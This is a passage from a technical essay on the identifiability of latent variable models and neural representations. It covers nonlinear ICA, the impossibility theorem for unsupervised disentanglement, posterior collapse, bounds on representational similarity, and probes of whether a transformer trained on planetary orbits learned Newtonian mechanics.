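Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, or ℓ₁″(s₁) equals ℓ₂″(s₂) for every pair of values, which can happen only if both are the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the result for any number of sources and trace it to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

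One can recover a source by finding the weighted sum of the measurements that is least Gaussian, since mixing independent variables tends to make them more Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape that is zero for a Gaussian, is −1.2 for each uniform source and −0.6 for their 45-degree mixture. With Gaussian sources, it is zero at every angle, and no weighted sum is less Gaussian than another.

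Linear ICA thus leaves only the order, sign and scale of the sources undetermined. However, it assumes that the mixing is linear, and neural-network decoders are nonlinear.

### Twisting a Gaussian

For a nonlinear decoder, T need not be a rotation by one fixed angle. Take a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and describe each point by its distance r from the centre and its direction φ. The density depends only on r, so φ is uniform round the circle whatever r is. Now turn each point by an angle α(r) that depends on its distance:

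T: (r, φ) → (r, φ + α(r))

T does not change any point's distance r from the centre, so the distribution of r stays the same. At any given distance, T rotates every point by the same angle, so the directions remain uniformly distributed. The joint distribution therefore does not change, and the two coordinates are still independent standard Gaussians.

Let α(r) = r radians, so that each point rotates about the origin by an angle equal to its distance r from the origin. The points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) move to (0.54, 0.84), (−0.83, 1.82) and (−2.97, 0.42), so a straight line from the origin becomes a spiral. If the old coordinates represented the size and colour of a shape, raising the new first coordinate from 1 to 3 while holding the second at 0 would change both size and colour. No weighted sums of the new coordinates would separate them again.

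α can be almost any function of r. For example, it can be zero everywhere except in a thin ring with r between 1 and 1.1, which holds about 6 per cent of the probability. The two models then use identical latent values for the other 94 per cent of cases and disagree inside the ring. The data therefore leave a whole function undetermined, compared with one number in the two-factor linear model.

### Independent sources from any data

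The French statistician Georges Darmois had found a still more general construction in 1952. Take any two continuous measurements x₁ and x₂, however closely they are related, and define

u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)
u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ given that X₁ = x₁)

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, then u₁ is their percentile for height and u₂ is their percentile for weight among people of the same height. By the definition of a percentile, u₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. The two percentiles also determine the person's height and weight, so they meet every requirement for a pair of independent sources that generate the data.

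Starting with weight works just as well. Suppose height and weight are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, and consider someone whose height is two standard deviations above average and whose weight is one above. Starting with height puts this person at the 98th percentile for height and the 40th for weight given height, while starting with weight puts them at the 84th for weight and the 96th for height given weight. One could also start with a combination of the measurements, such as body mass index, and then take the percentile of height among people with the same value. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, since independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as an independent component.

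Assuming non-Gaussian sources does not help in this case, because stretching each variable separately can give it any continuous distribution. The false sources can therefore have exactly the same distributions as the true ones.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) generalized these observations in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, which later work usually cites in its 1999 journal version. They showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and explained how to construct whole families of them. Hyvärinen specifies in *Publications*, an annotated list on his website, that this result is for data without temporal structure. Hyvärinen and Pajunen also recovered a nearly unique solution by severely restricting the mixing function. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable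 Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credit their paper with two ways of constructing false solutions, Darmois's and one that uses measure-preserving transformations, the general class that includes the twist.

Most data are not a linear mixture of independent sources, so linear ICA can fail, and a researcher learns something about the data when it succeeds. An unrestricted nonlinear model can always find independent sources, even for height and weight, which nobody thinks arise from two unrelated causes. Finding independent sources with such a model is therefore not evidence that the process that produced the data had independent parts.

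### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same difficulty in the 2010s when they tried to learn disentangled representations without labels. In a disentangled representation, changing one underlying factor of the data, such as the size of an object, changes only one learned variable. Several variants of the VAE seemed to succeed. The β-VAE, for instance, gives more weight to the term in the training score that compares the encoder's output with the prior, multiplying it by a number β greater than 1. This pushes the latent variables towards independence.

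Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, proved that no such method can work for arbitrary models. Their theorem assumes at least two latent variables that are independent under the prior. It guarantees infinitely many invertible maps f that leave the prior unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The proof constructs them in stages:

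1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, which makes all of them uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the value of a standard Gaussian that has that percentile. The variables now form a round Gaussian cloud.
3. Apply a rotation or reflection whose matrix contains no zeros, so that it mixes every variable with every other.
4. Undo the second stage and then the first, which restores the original prior.

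Suppose the factors are size and colour, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the third stage is a rotation by 45 degrees. A shape with size 0.9 and colour 0.5 becomes (1.28, 0) at the second stage, (0.91, 0.91) at the third and (0.82, 0.82) at the end. Reducing the size to 0.1 while keeping the colour at 0.5 changes the result to (0.18, 0.18), so changing one factor changes both variables.

Suppose a method recovers size and colour perfectly. The same pictures could have come from a process whose real factors were the mixed variables, and relative to those factors the method's output is completely entangled. A method given only the pictures cannot be right in both cases. Rewarding independence, as in the β-VAE, does not help, because the mixed variables are exactly as independent as the originals.

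Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that the result would not surprise anyone who knew nonlinear ICA. Their theorem adds an explicit construction in which each new latent variable depends on all the original ones. It covers only independent priors, but Kumar and Poole later extended it to correlated ones.

### Twelve thousand trained models

The same paper also reported an experiment, because the theorem does not settle what happens when people train real networks. It compared six VAE-based methods on seven sets of images, including simple shapes (a dataset called dSprites), three-dimensional objects and toy cars. On each set, the researchers trained each method with six settings of its regularisation strength (β, in the case of the β-VAE) and 50 random seeds per setting. The resulting 12,600 models took about two and a half GPU-years of computing. They all had the same architecture, with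 ten latent variables.

The researchers knew the true factors behind each image because these datasets vary them systematically. They withheld the factors during training and used them only to score the results. One of the six scores, the mutual information gap, measures how much more the most informative latent variable reveals about a factor than the second most informative one does. A large gap means that information about the factor is concentrated in a single variable.

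The choice of method accounted for only 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together accounted for 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. Because of the seed, runs with poor settings often beat runs with good ones. The researchers found no quantity available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the ELBO, that reliably picked out the well-disentangled models.

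With minor exceptions, stronger regularisation made latent values sampled from the encoder less correlated, which is what the methods directly encourage. But researchers usually use the mean of the encoder's output as the representation, and for most methods those means became more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples, though the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because few of the models were well disentangled.

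These results agree with the theorem but do not demonstrate it, because the theorem compares models with exactly the same p(x), and the trained models differed in how well they fitted the data. Some of the variation between seeds may have come from training that stopped short of the best solution. The experiment does give strong evidence that, in practice, nobody could tell from unlabelled images which of these models to trust.

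In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and an eighth dataset, photographs of a robotic arm. The main conclusions held. They also found that the scores differed systematically in which representations they rated as disentangled. Much of the later theory is about which extra information or restrictions would make the latent variables identifiable, such as the order of events in time, a label attached to each observation, or limits on the decoder.

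### When the data say nothing about z

In the limiting case, unlike the cases so far, p(x|z) does not depend on z, so an observation carries no information about the latent variables. Every value of z predicts the data equally well, and any map T leaves p(x) unchanged, even if it does not preserve the prior.

In practice, the likelihood p(x|z) of a fitted model can be constant in z. The posterior p(z|x) then equals the prior p(z), so observing x reveals nothing about z. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood is constant in z. By Bayes' rule, p(z|x) is proportional to p(z) p(x|z). If p(x|z) is constant in z, normalising leaves p(z). Conversely, if p(z|x) equals p(z), then p(x|z) must be constant in z.

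A collapsed model can be exactly as likely as an informative one. In one example, the data form two well-separated clusters of equal size, with distributions P₁ and P₂, and the latent variable is a label that is 1 or 2 with equal probability. In one fit, label 1 produces points from P₁ and label 2 produces points from P₂. In another, each label produces points from the even mixture ½P₁ + ½P₂. Averaging over the labels gives ½P₁ + ½P₂ in both cases, so both fits reach the maximum likelihood, but the label identifies a cluster only in the first. The second fit is possible because the decoder is flexible enough to produce both clusters from a single label.

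Collapse can also be a matter of degree. If x = z + noise and z is standard Gaussian, the variance of z once x is known is σ²/(1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. When σ = 0.1, this is about 0.01, so x determines z closely. When σ = 10, it is about 0.99, close to the prior variance of 1. Wang and colleagues saw the same progression in a model with two latent variables and five measurements. They used a sampling method that does not restrict the form of p(z|x), so a limited encoder could not have caused it. An overly simple encoder can cause collapse by itself, but their proof does not cover that separate problem.

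In text models, a decoder that sees all the earlier words can often predict the next one without using z. On text from Yahoo, a standard VAE had no active latent variables, meaning none whose average value varied noticeably from one text to another. In a version that Wang and colleagues designed to prevent collapse, 80 per cent were active. The two models fitted held-out text almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −519.7 and −519.5. But on images of clothing, the version with active latent variables fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −242.3 against −258.8.

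Their design ensures that every value of z gives a different distribution over x. This rules out collapse, but z can still be transformed without changing the distribution of the data. In the two test-score models from factor analysis, different factor values also always predict different average scores, yet the factors themselves differ between the two models.

### Do inductive biases rescue trained models?

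The impossibility theorem is about arbitrary models, but every real network has a particular architecture, training objective and optimiser, which together may favour one of the many solutions that fit the data. Locatello and colleagues make this point themselves, and conclude only that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases in both the model and the data.

The VAE's restricted encoder is one such bias, and its effect can be calculated in the test-score example. Suppose the noise in each measurement has variance 1. In the unrotated model, the two factors have variances 0.2 and 0.5 given the scores and are uncorrelated. In the rotated model, both variances are 0.35 and the covariance is 0.15. Most VAEs use an encoder that treats the latent variables as uncorrelated given x. This encoder can match the unrotated distribution exactly, but its best approximation to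 the rotated one has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.10. The rotated model's ELBO is therefore lower by about 0.10 for every observation, even though the likelihood is identical, so training on the ELBO will produce the unrotated model.

Kumar and Poole proved a general version of this and tested it on 4,000 artificial data points with two latent variables. They trained many VAEs for different lengths of time and measured the angle between the true latent variables and the inferred ones. With the restricted encoder, the runs converged on a single solution, apart from the order and signs of the variables, as the ELBO rose. This requires the latent variables to have different variances given x. If A were diag(2, 2), the two variances would be equal and every rotation would have the same ELBO.

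So the reply is correct that training can favour one solution where the theorem allows infinitely many, but that solution may be the wrong one. Suppose the scores really came from the rotated model, in which a general ability affects both tests. The data would have the same distribution as before, so the ELBO would again be higher for the unrotated model, and a perfectly trained VAE would learn two separate abilities. In the terms of Nelson and colleagues, the bias has made the representation statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable.

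Here the bias favours factors whose effects on the data are perpendicular, as the columns of diag(2, 1) are and those of the rotated matrix are not. Buchholz and colleagues cite several studies in which VAE training also pushed nonlinear decoders towards perpendicular effects, and suggest that this may help explain why VAEs often recover meaningful factors. Whether the bias helps in a given case depends on whether the real factors have perpendicular effects, which cannot be determined from p(x).

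The bias would select one solution under perfect training, but it did not do so reliably in the large experiment. All 12,600 models had encoders of the restricted kind, so in theory rotating their latent variables should have changed the ELBO, yet the scores varied widely between seeds. Kumar and Poole suggest three possible explanations, which they did not test: the runs may have stopped at imperfect solutions, the datasets were finite, or the scores react to harmless changes such as stretching a single variable.

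Tuning the bias on data whose factors are known does not reliably help on other data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by choosing the method and strength that scored best in one case and comparing the result with a model picked at random. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the tuned choice did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the score also differed. Good settings carried over consistently only between dSprites and a version of it with random colours, and even there, knowing them did not make it possible to tell a good seed from a bad one.

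## When the fit is only nearly equal

The constructions so far, from the coin simulation to the twisted Gaussian, compare models that give exactly the same probabilities. Trained networks never match this exactly, since even two runs on the same data stop at slightly different losses. A theorem that assumes identical predictions therefore applies to them only if its conclusion still holds when the predictions differ slightly. Whether it does depends on how one measures the difference and on which part of the model is free to change.

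### Predictors that fix their last layer up to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study networks that predict a label y from an input x by the formula

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum over all labels y′.

A language model's last layer represents the input x as a vector f(x) of M numbers, and the network stores a vector g(y) of the same length for each token y. The token's logit is the dot product f(x)·g(y). GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT compute logits this way, as do ordinary image classifiers, with class labels in place of tokens.

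Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of its transpose, leaves the scores unchanged, because (Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g. For example, if f(x) = (1, 2) and g(y) = (3, 1), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. If A adds the second coordinate of f to the first, then f(x) becomes (3, 2), g(y) becomes (3, −2), and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5.

Roeder and colleagues prove that f has no other freedom. Suppose that (f, g) and (f′, g′) give the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of label a by that of label b cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

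f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).

Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(a) − g(b) for M pairs of labels, and let L′ be the matrix for the same pairs in the other network. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x), where the matrix L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ is the same for every input. Lee and Kondor reach the same conclusion from equal scores, whereas this derivation uses equal probabilities.

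The proof requires L and L′ to be invertible, so the label differences must point in M independent directions. This diversity condition requires at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 can easily meet it, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions, but a classifier with ten classes and hundreds of numbers in its last layer cannot. In such a classifier, any part of f(x) perpendicular to all the label differences has no effect on the predictions, so training on the labels does not determine it.

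### A small KL divergence between very different representations

Training a predictor usually means lowering its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(y|x) over the data. If the data come from some model, another model's loss exceeds the minimum by the KL divergence between the two, averaged over inputs. Nearly perfect training therefore makes this divergence small. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a small divergence does not guarantee similar representations.

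A small version of their construction has six labels and M = 2. One network places its label vectors at 60-degree intervals around a circle of radius ρ, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. For each input, f(x) has length 1 and points toward the correct label's vector. A second network uses the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 6, 4 and moves each cluster of inputs along with its label.

In both networks the correct label scores ρ, its two neighbours on the circle score ρ/2, and the other labels score less. If ρ = 20, the correct label has a probability of about 0.9999 and each neighbour about 0.00005. The networks differ only in which labels receive the tiny probabilities. Both have a cross-entropy loss of about 0.00009, and the KL divergence between them averages 0.002. Doubling ρ reduces the divergence to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ without changing f(x).

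No linear map connects the two representations. Labels 1 and 4 lie opposite each other in the original network, and a linear map always sends opposite points to opposite points, but in the rearranged network these labels are neighbours. The best linear formula for predicting one representation from the other explains only about 6 per cent of the variance. A linear probe can separate labels 1, 2 and 3 from labels 4, 5 and 6 in the original network but not in the rearranged one.

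Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result for any M and at least M + 1 labels. In simulations of the construction, they measured the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map connects two representations and 0 when no weighted sum of one correlates with any weighted sum of the other. As ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation stayed at or below 0.001, compared with 0.17 in the six-label example. The construction works because the KL divergence weights each difference in log probability by the label's probability, so disagreements about nearly impossible labels add almost nothing to the total. Language models have many such labels, since only a few tokens are plausible after most texts.

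A construction like this shows that such pairs exist, but not that training finds them. To look for them, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with only two numbers in the last layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the cluster of lorries lay between those of cars and ships, and in another between those of cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between the two runs' representations was 0.55.

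This is good evidence that networks with equal performance can have different representations. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the two runs were not close in distribution. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, while guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives a loss of only 2.3. The two-dimensional layer also forces ten clusters into a plane, where it is hard for them to avoid being neighbours.

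### Distances that count improbable labels

The proof of linear identifiability uses log probabilities, and a measure of closeness that also uses them can avoid the problem. Nielsen and colleagues define one called the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label y, it takes log p(y|x) in each model and divides it by the standard deviation of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) across inputs, where y₀ is a fixed reference label. It then measures how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs. It also makes a similar comparison across labels for a chosen set of inputs. The distance is the largest discrepancy found, apart from two terms with a very small weight that make it a proper metric. Since each label has its own scale, a label with a probability of a billionth can count as much as one with a probability of a half.

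If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale where 0 means linearly equivalent, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only if it is below 1, so ε must be under 0.25 for two dimensions and under 0.0005 for a thousand. For the CIFAR-10 pair, ε was about 1.55. In experiments on artificial data, however, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to be informative. These experiments used hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, with up to twenty runs of each width.

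A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure, the logit distance. For each input, it subtracts the average score from each model's scores and sums the squared differences between the two models. The logit distance is the square root of the average of these sums over inputs. In the six-label example it is about 48 when ρ = 20 and 95 when ρ = 40, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The paper proves that if the logit distance is small relative to how much the scores vary across inputs, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1. It also shows that a concept a linear classifier can read from one model remains approximately readable from the other.

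A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if neither model gives any label a probability below some τ > 0:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, and the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic factors.

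Distillation experiments, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs, tested the practical consequences. On an artificial dataset with seven labels, students that minimised the KL divergence and students that minimised squared logit differences both classified 99.9 per cent of inputs correctly. However, the mean canonical correlation between student and teacher representations was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.76. On pictures of birds, linear classifiers using the KL students' representations identified attributes such as crest colour only slightly better than guessing among 33 options. With students trained on absolute logit differences, the classifiers' accuracy was within 17 percentage points of their accuracy with the teacher.

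These comparisons support logit matching as a way to preserve a teacher's representation, but they do not isolate the effect of the KL divergence. On the artificial data and the bird data, the students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so some of the difference may come from less successful optimisation.

### Many observed variables and an unknown prior

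Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, consider a different kind of model. Suppose people answer p yes-or-no questions in a test. Each person has a short list z of hidden traits, and the probability of a "yes" to question j is

P(xⱼ = 1 | z) = s(βⱼ + αⱼ·z),

where s is a known S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. The number βⱼ sets how readily people say "yes", and αⱼ sets how strongly the answer depends on each trait. The answers are independent once z is known. Statisticians often assume that z is Gaussian in the population, but here its distribution G can have almost any shape, with its mean fixed at 0 and its covariance matrix at the identity.

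This extra freedom makes exact identification impossible for almost every setting of the parameters. Ten questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so the data give 1,023 independent probabilities, while G has infinitely many degrees of freedom. If one βⱼ changes slightly, a suitable change in the shape of G can restore the probability of every pattern. In Cui and Xu's example, G starts as a standard Gaussian and its density changes only between −1 and 1. The new distribution can also match the old one's mean, variance and any finite number of higher moments, so specifying more moments would not make the parameters identifiable.

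However, the change in the parameters has to be very small when p is large. After allowing for rotations of z, Cui and Xu prove that any two parameter settings with exactly the same distribution of answers differ by at most

C exp(−c(log p)²),

where C and c are positive constants that do not depend on p. This shrinks faster than 1/p, 1/p² or any other power. The theorem does not give the value of c, but if it were 0.1, going from 10 to 100 questions would divide the bound by about 5, going from 100 to 1,000 by about 14, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 by about 41.

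The reason is that each question provides another measurement of the same traits. Even without the few questions whose parameters are in doubt, the answers to the others locate a person's z with an error of order 1/√p, which leaves little room to reshape G. The proof expands the parameters in powers of this error. Stopping after N terms leaves a remainder of at most e^(CN²) p^(−(N+1)/2), and letting N grow in proportion to log p gives the stated rate.

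In simulations with one trait and six questions, a change in G could hide only about a one-part-in-10³⁴ change in the scale of the α's. With three traits the ambiguity was larger. These figures cover only a few chosen directions of change, because searching for the worst case would have taken too much computation. The theorem also fixes the number of traits in advance, because reshaping G can hide an additional trait with a weak effect. The distribution G is harder to determine than the parameters, and the bound on its ambiguity shrinks only as 1/√p.

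### Why the two results are compatible

| | Nielsen and colleagues, 2025 | Cui and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Predicts one label from an observed input | Describes p answers that depend on hidden traits |
| Free to change | The functions f and g | The parameters, within fixed bounds, and the distribution of the traits |
| Agreement between models | Small KL divergence | Exactly equal probabilities |
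| What grows | The length ρ of the label vectors | The number p of answers |
| Result | Representations can stay far from linearly related | Parameters become nearly equal, up to a rotation |

For the label predictors, exact agreement forces a linear relation between representations, so the problem arises only when the models agree nearly but not exactly. Cui and Xu's theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns models that agree exactly and still have different parameters. A model fitted to a finite sample also has ordinary estimation error, which Cui and Xu treat separately. They leave to future work a method that reliably makes this error small while learning both the parameters and G.

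Adding a question to a test adds another observed variable that depends on z, whereas adding a token to a vocabulary adds another possible value of the single variable y. The new token is usually improbable, which makes τ smaller and the KL bound weaker. Cui and Xu also bound the α's and β's, which rules out anything like letting ρ grow without limit.

Having a million pixels in an image does not make a VAE identifiable. The twist in the previous section leaves p(x) unchanged for any number of pixels, because a flexible decoder can compensate for it. Cui and Xu's decoder applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the traits, so it cannot do this. They suggest studying more general nonlinear decoders in later research.

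### From the last layer to earlier ones

The results for label predictors require the scores to be linear in f(x), which is true only of the last layer. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers by allowing a small error in the representation. They call a model statistically ε-nearly identifiable if, for any two parameter settings that reach the minimum expected loss, a map of the stated kind brings the two representations within ε of each other on essentially every input. In the structural version, the representation must instead come within ε of the true latent variables.

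Split a network into an encoder f, which produces the chosen layer, and a decoder g, which contains all the later layers. Assume that every optimal network computes the same outputs g(f(x)). If the decoders preserve distances, then two inputs must be equally far apart in the chosen layer of either network, because their outputs are. Two sets of points with the same distances between them differ only by a rigid map. More generally, suppose that each decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The representations then agree, up to a rigid map, with an error of at most

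ε = c√(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. The square root makes the bound demanding: it is about 0.14 when L = 0.01 and 0.46 when L = 0.1, before multiplying by c and Δ.

A limit on L excludes tricks such as doubling a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights. But it also excludes any layer that encodes information the later layers discard. If a change in the angle of the light changes the layer's values but not the outputs, the later layers shrink the distance between those values to zero, so no finite L exists. Classifiers are supposed to discard such differences, so the condition seems more natural for autoencoders, which have to reproduce their input. Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to test directly. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where they could control L through the choice of activation function, pairs of runs agreed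 more closely when L was smaller.

Whitening followed by independent component analysis (ICA) can then remove much of the remaining freedom. Whitening rescales the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which reduces an unknown linear map to an unknown rotation or reflection. ICA then determines that rotation or reflection, except for the order and signs of the coordinates. Nelson and colleagues prove that a small error ε before these steps becomes at most Kε + K′ε² afterwards, where K and K′ depend on the covariance of the representation and on the version of ICA.

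They measured this on pairs of separately trained networks, expressing the average error as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid map and 0.131 after the best linear map. ICA, applied without using one network to align the other, reduced the error from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the rigid map's improvement. ICA achieved 40 per cent of that improvement for two ResNet-18 image classifiers and almost 60 per cent for a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. ICA helped in every case, but it left most of the rotation between the language models unresolved.

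Agreement between runs is only statistical identifiability. To recover the true latent variables, Nelson and colleagues must also assume that the variables are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process that turns them into data nearly preserves small distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. A white square sliding across a black picture satisfies the distance condition, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. The impossibility theorem for disentanglement does not apply here, because it allows decoders that distort distances by any amount.

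On four sets of images with known factors, a plain autoencoder followed by ICA scored 0.65 on average for modularity, the degree to which each learned variable encodes only one factor. The same autoencoder without ICA scored 0.39, and the best specialised method, a β-VAE, scored 0.59. On photographs of a real robot, another VAE variant scored 0.51 and the ICA method scored 0.44. The comparison used the true factors to choose each method's settings, so these are best-case scores that someone without labels may not reach.

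Nelson and colleagues also tried the method on a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, where differences between laboratory plates can obscure the effect of altering a gene. They trained a classifier on some plates to tell altered cells from unaltered ones and tested it on others. For the gene MTOR, the classifier's score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after whitening, and 0.705 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679. All three whitened versions contain the same information, but the choice of axes mattered because the classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. Adding ICA to whitening raised the score for all six genes tested. This shows that the new axes are useful for this task, but the experiment had no record of the true biological factors, so it could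 not establish whether each axis corresponds to a real cause.

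## What networks trained on planetary orbits represent

Researchers who simulate planetary orbits choose the law of gravity, so they know what produced the data, unlike with the microscope images. A network could predict these orbits by extending each one along its ellipse, as Kepler's laws allow, by calculating a force, as Newton's law does, or by a method that resembles neither.

### An accurate predictor of orbits

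Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the coordinates of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the planets' pull on one another. Coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun). The researchers divided this range into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token.

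On new solar systems, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance (R² above 0.9999). Compared with a baseline that left each planet where it was, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had also learned the world model behind the data. They use "world model" to mean a hidden state that every prediction depends on, such as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

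### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe tests how a trained network extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. The network's inductive bias determines how it extrapolates. If the network has learned a world model, its extrapolations should depend only on that model's state.

The procedure is simplest for the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. The state is the position on the board, which different orders of moves can produce. The probe then works as follows:

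1. Assign each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move sequences leading to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Return to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across the 100 runs.

If the network extrapolates from the board, its predictions for two sequences should match in every run when the sequences reach the same board, and only about as often as chance when they reach different boards. One score measures how consistently the network makes the same prediction for sequences that reach the same board, and another measures how well it distinguishes sequences that reach different boards. Both scores are 1 for a perfect learner and 0 for an uninformative one.

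The transformer chose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time but scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. One reason seems to be that it grouped boards by their legal next moves. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, many of the wrong boards it produced still had the same legal moves as the true board. Telling such boards apart doesn't help predict a legal next move, so the training task does little to make the network separate them.

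Despite the low scores, training on Othello greatly improved the transformer's performance on new tasks that depend on the board. For example, its accuracy at judging which player had more pieces rose from 75 to 96 per cent. Yet a transformer with the same architecture but no such training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training made the probe scores worse. Random labels may be a harsher test than the tasks people care about, since counting pieces does not require a separate response to every board. Still, Vafa and colleagues report that, across architectures, better probe scores were associated with better transfer to three tasks that depend on the board.

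For orbits, the states vary continuously and the outputs are numbers. Each of the 100 small datasets labels its sequences with a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state. Let m_D(x) be the network's prediction for sequence x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The similarity of its predictions for two sequences is

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over D of [m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ)]².

The researchers calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The network's similarities would have matched the oracle's if it had extrapolated the same way, but they did not. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

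Vafa and colleagues say that the format in which a network stores the state doesn't affect their probe, because the probe checks only whether two states are equal. This is true of the Othello version, but the labels in the orbit version are weighted sums of positions, velocities and masses. If a network stored the same information as the shape of the orbit and the planet's place on it, the labels would be complicated functions of what it stored, which could lower its score. A different format would not so easily explain the different predictions for nearly identical states, since orbits with almost the same positions, velocities and masses also have almost the same shape.

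### Five laws from one network

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, training it on the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. Newton's formula is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. From five samples of the network's predictions, the search produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an oracle that had the true state, the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

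Vafa and colleagues call the samples "galaxies" and conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each. According to their appendix, however, the samples were different random selections of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits that network's function well, a search through sines, cosines and exponentials may settle on a different formula for each sample. The search works on the oracle's accurate predictions, but that doesn't show that the five formulas describe five laws inside the network. It is safer to conclude that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

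### Do the trajectories determine the force?

There is a more basic objection to the force test. The acceleration of a planet of mass m around a star of mass M is the force divided by m:

GMm/r² ÷ m = GM/r².

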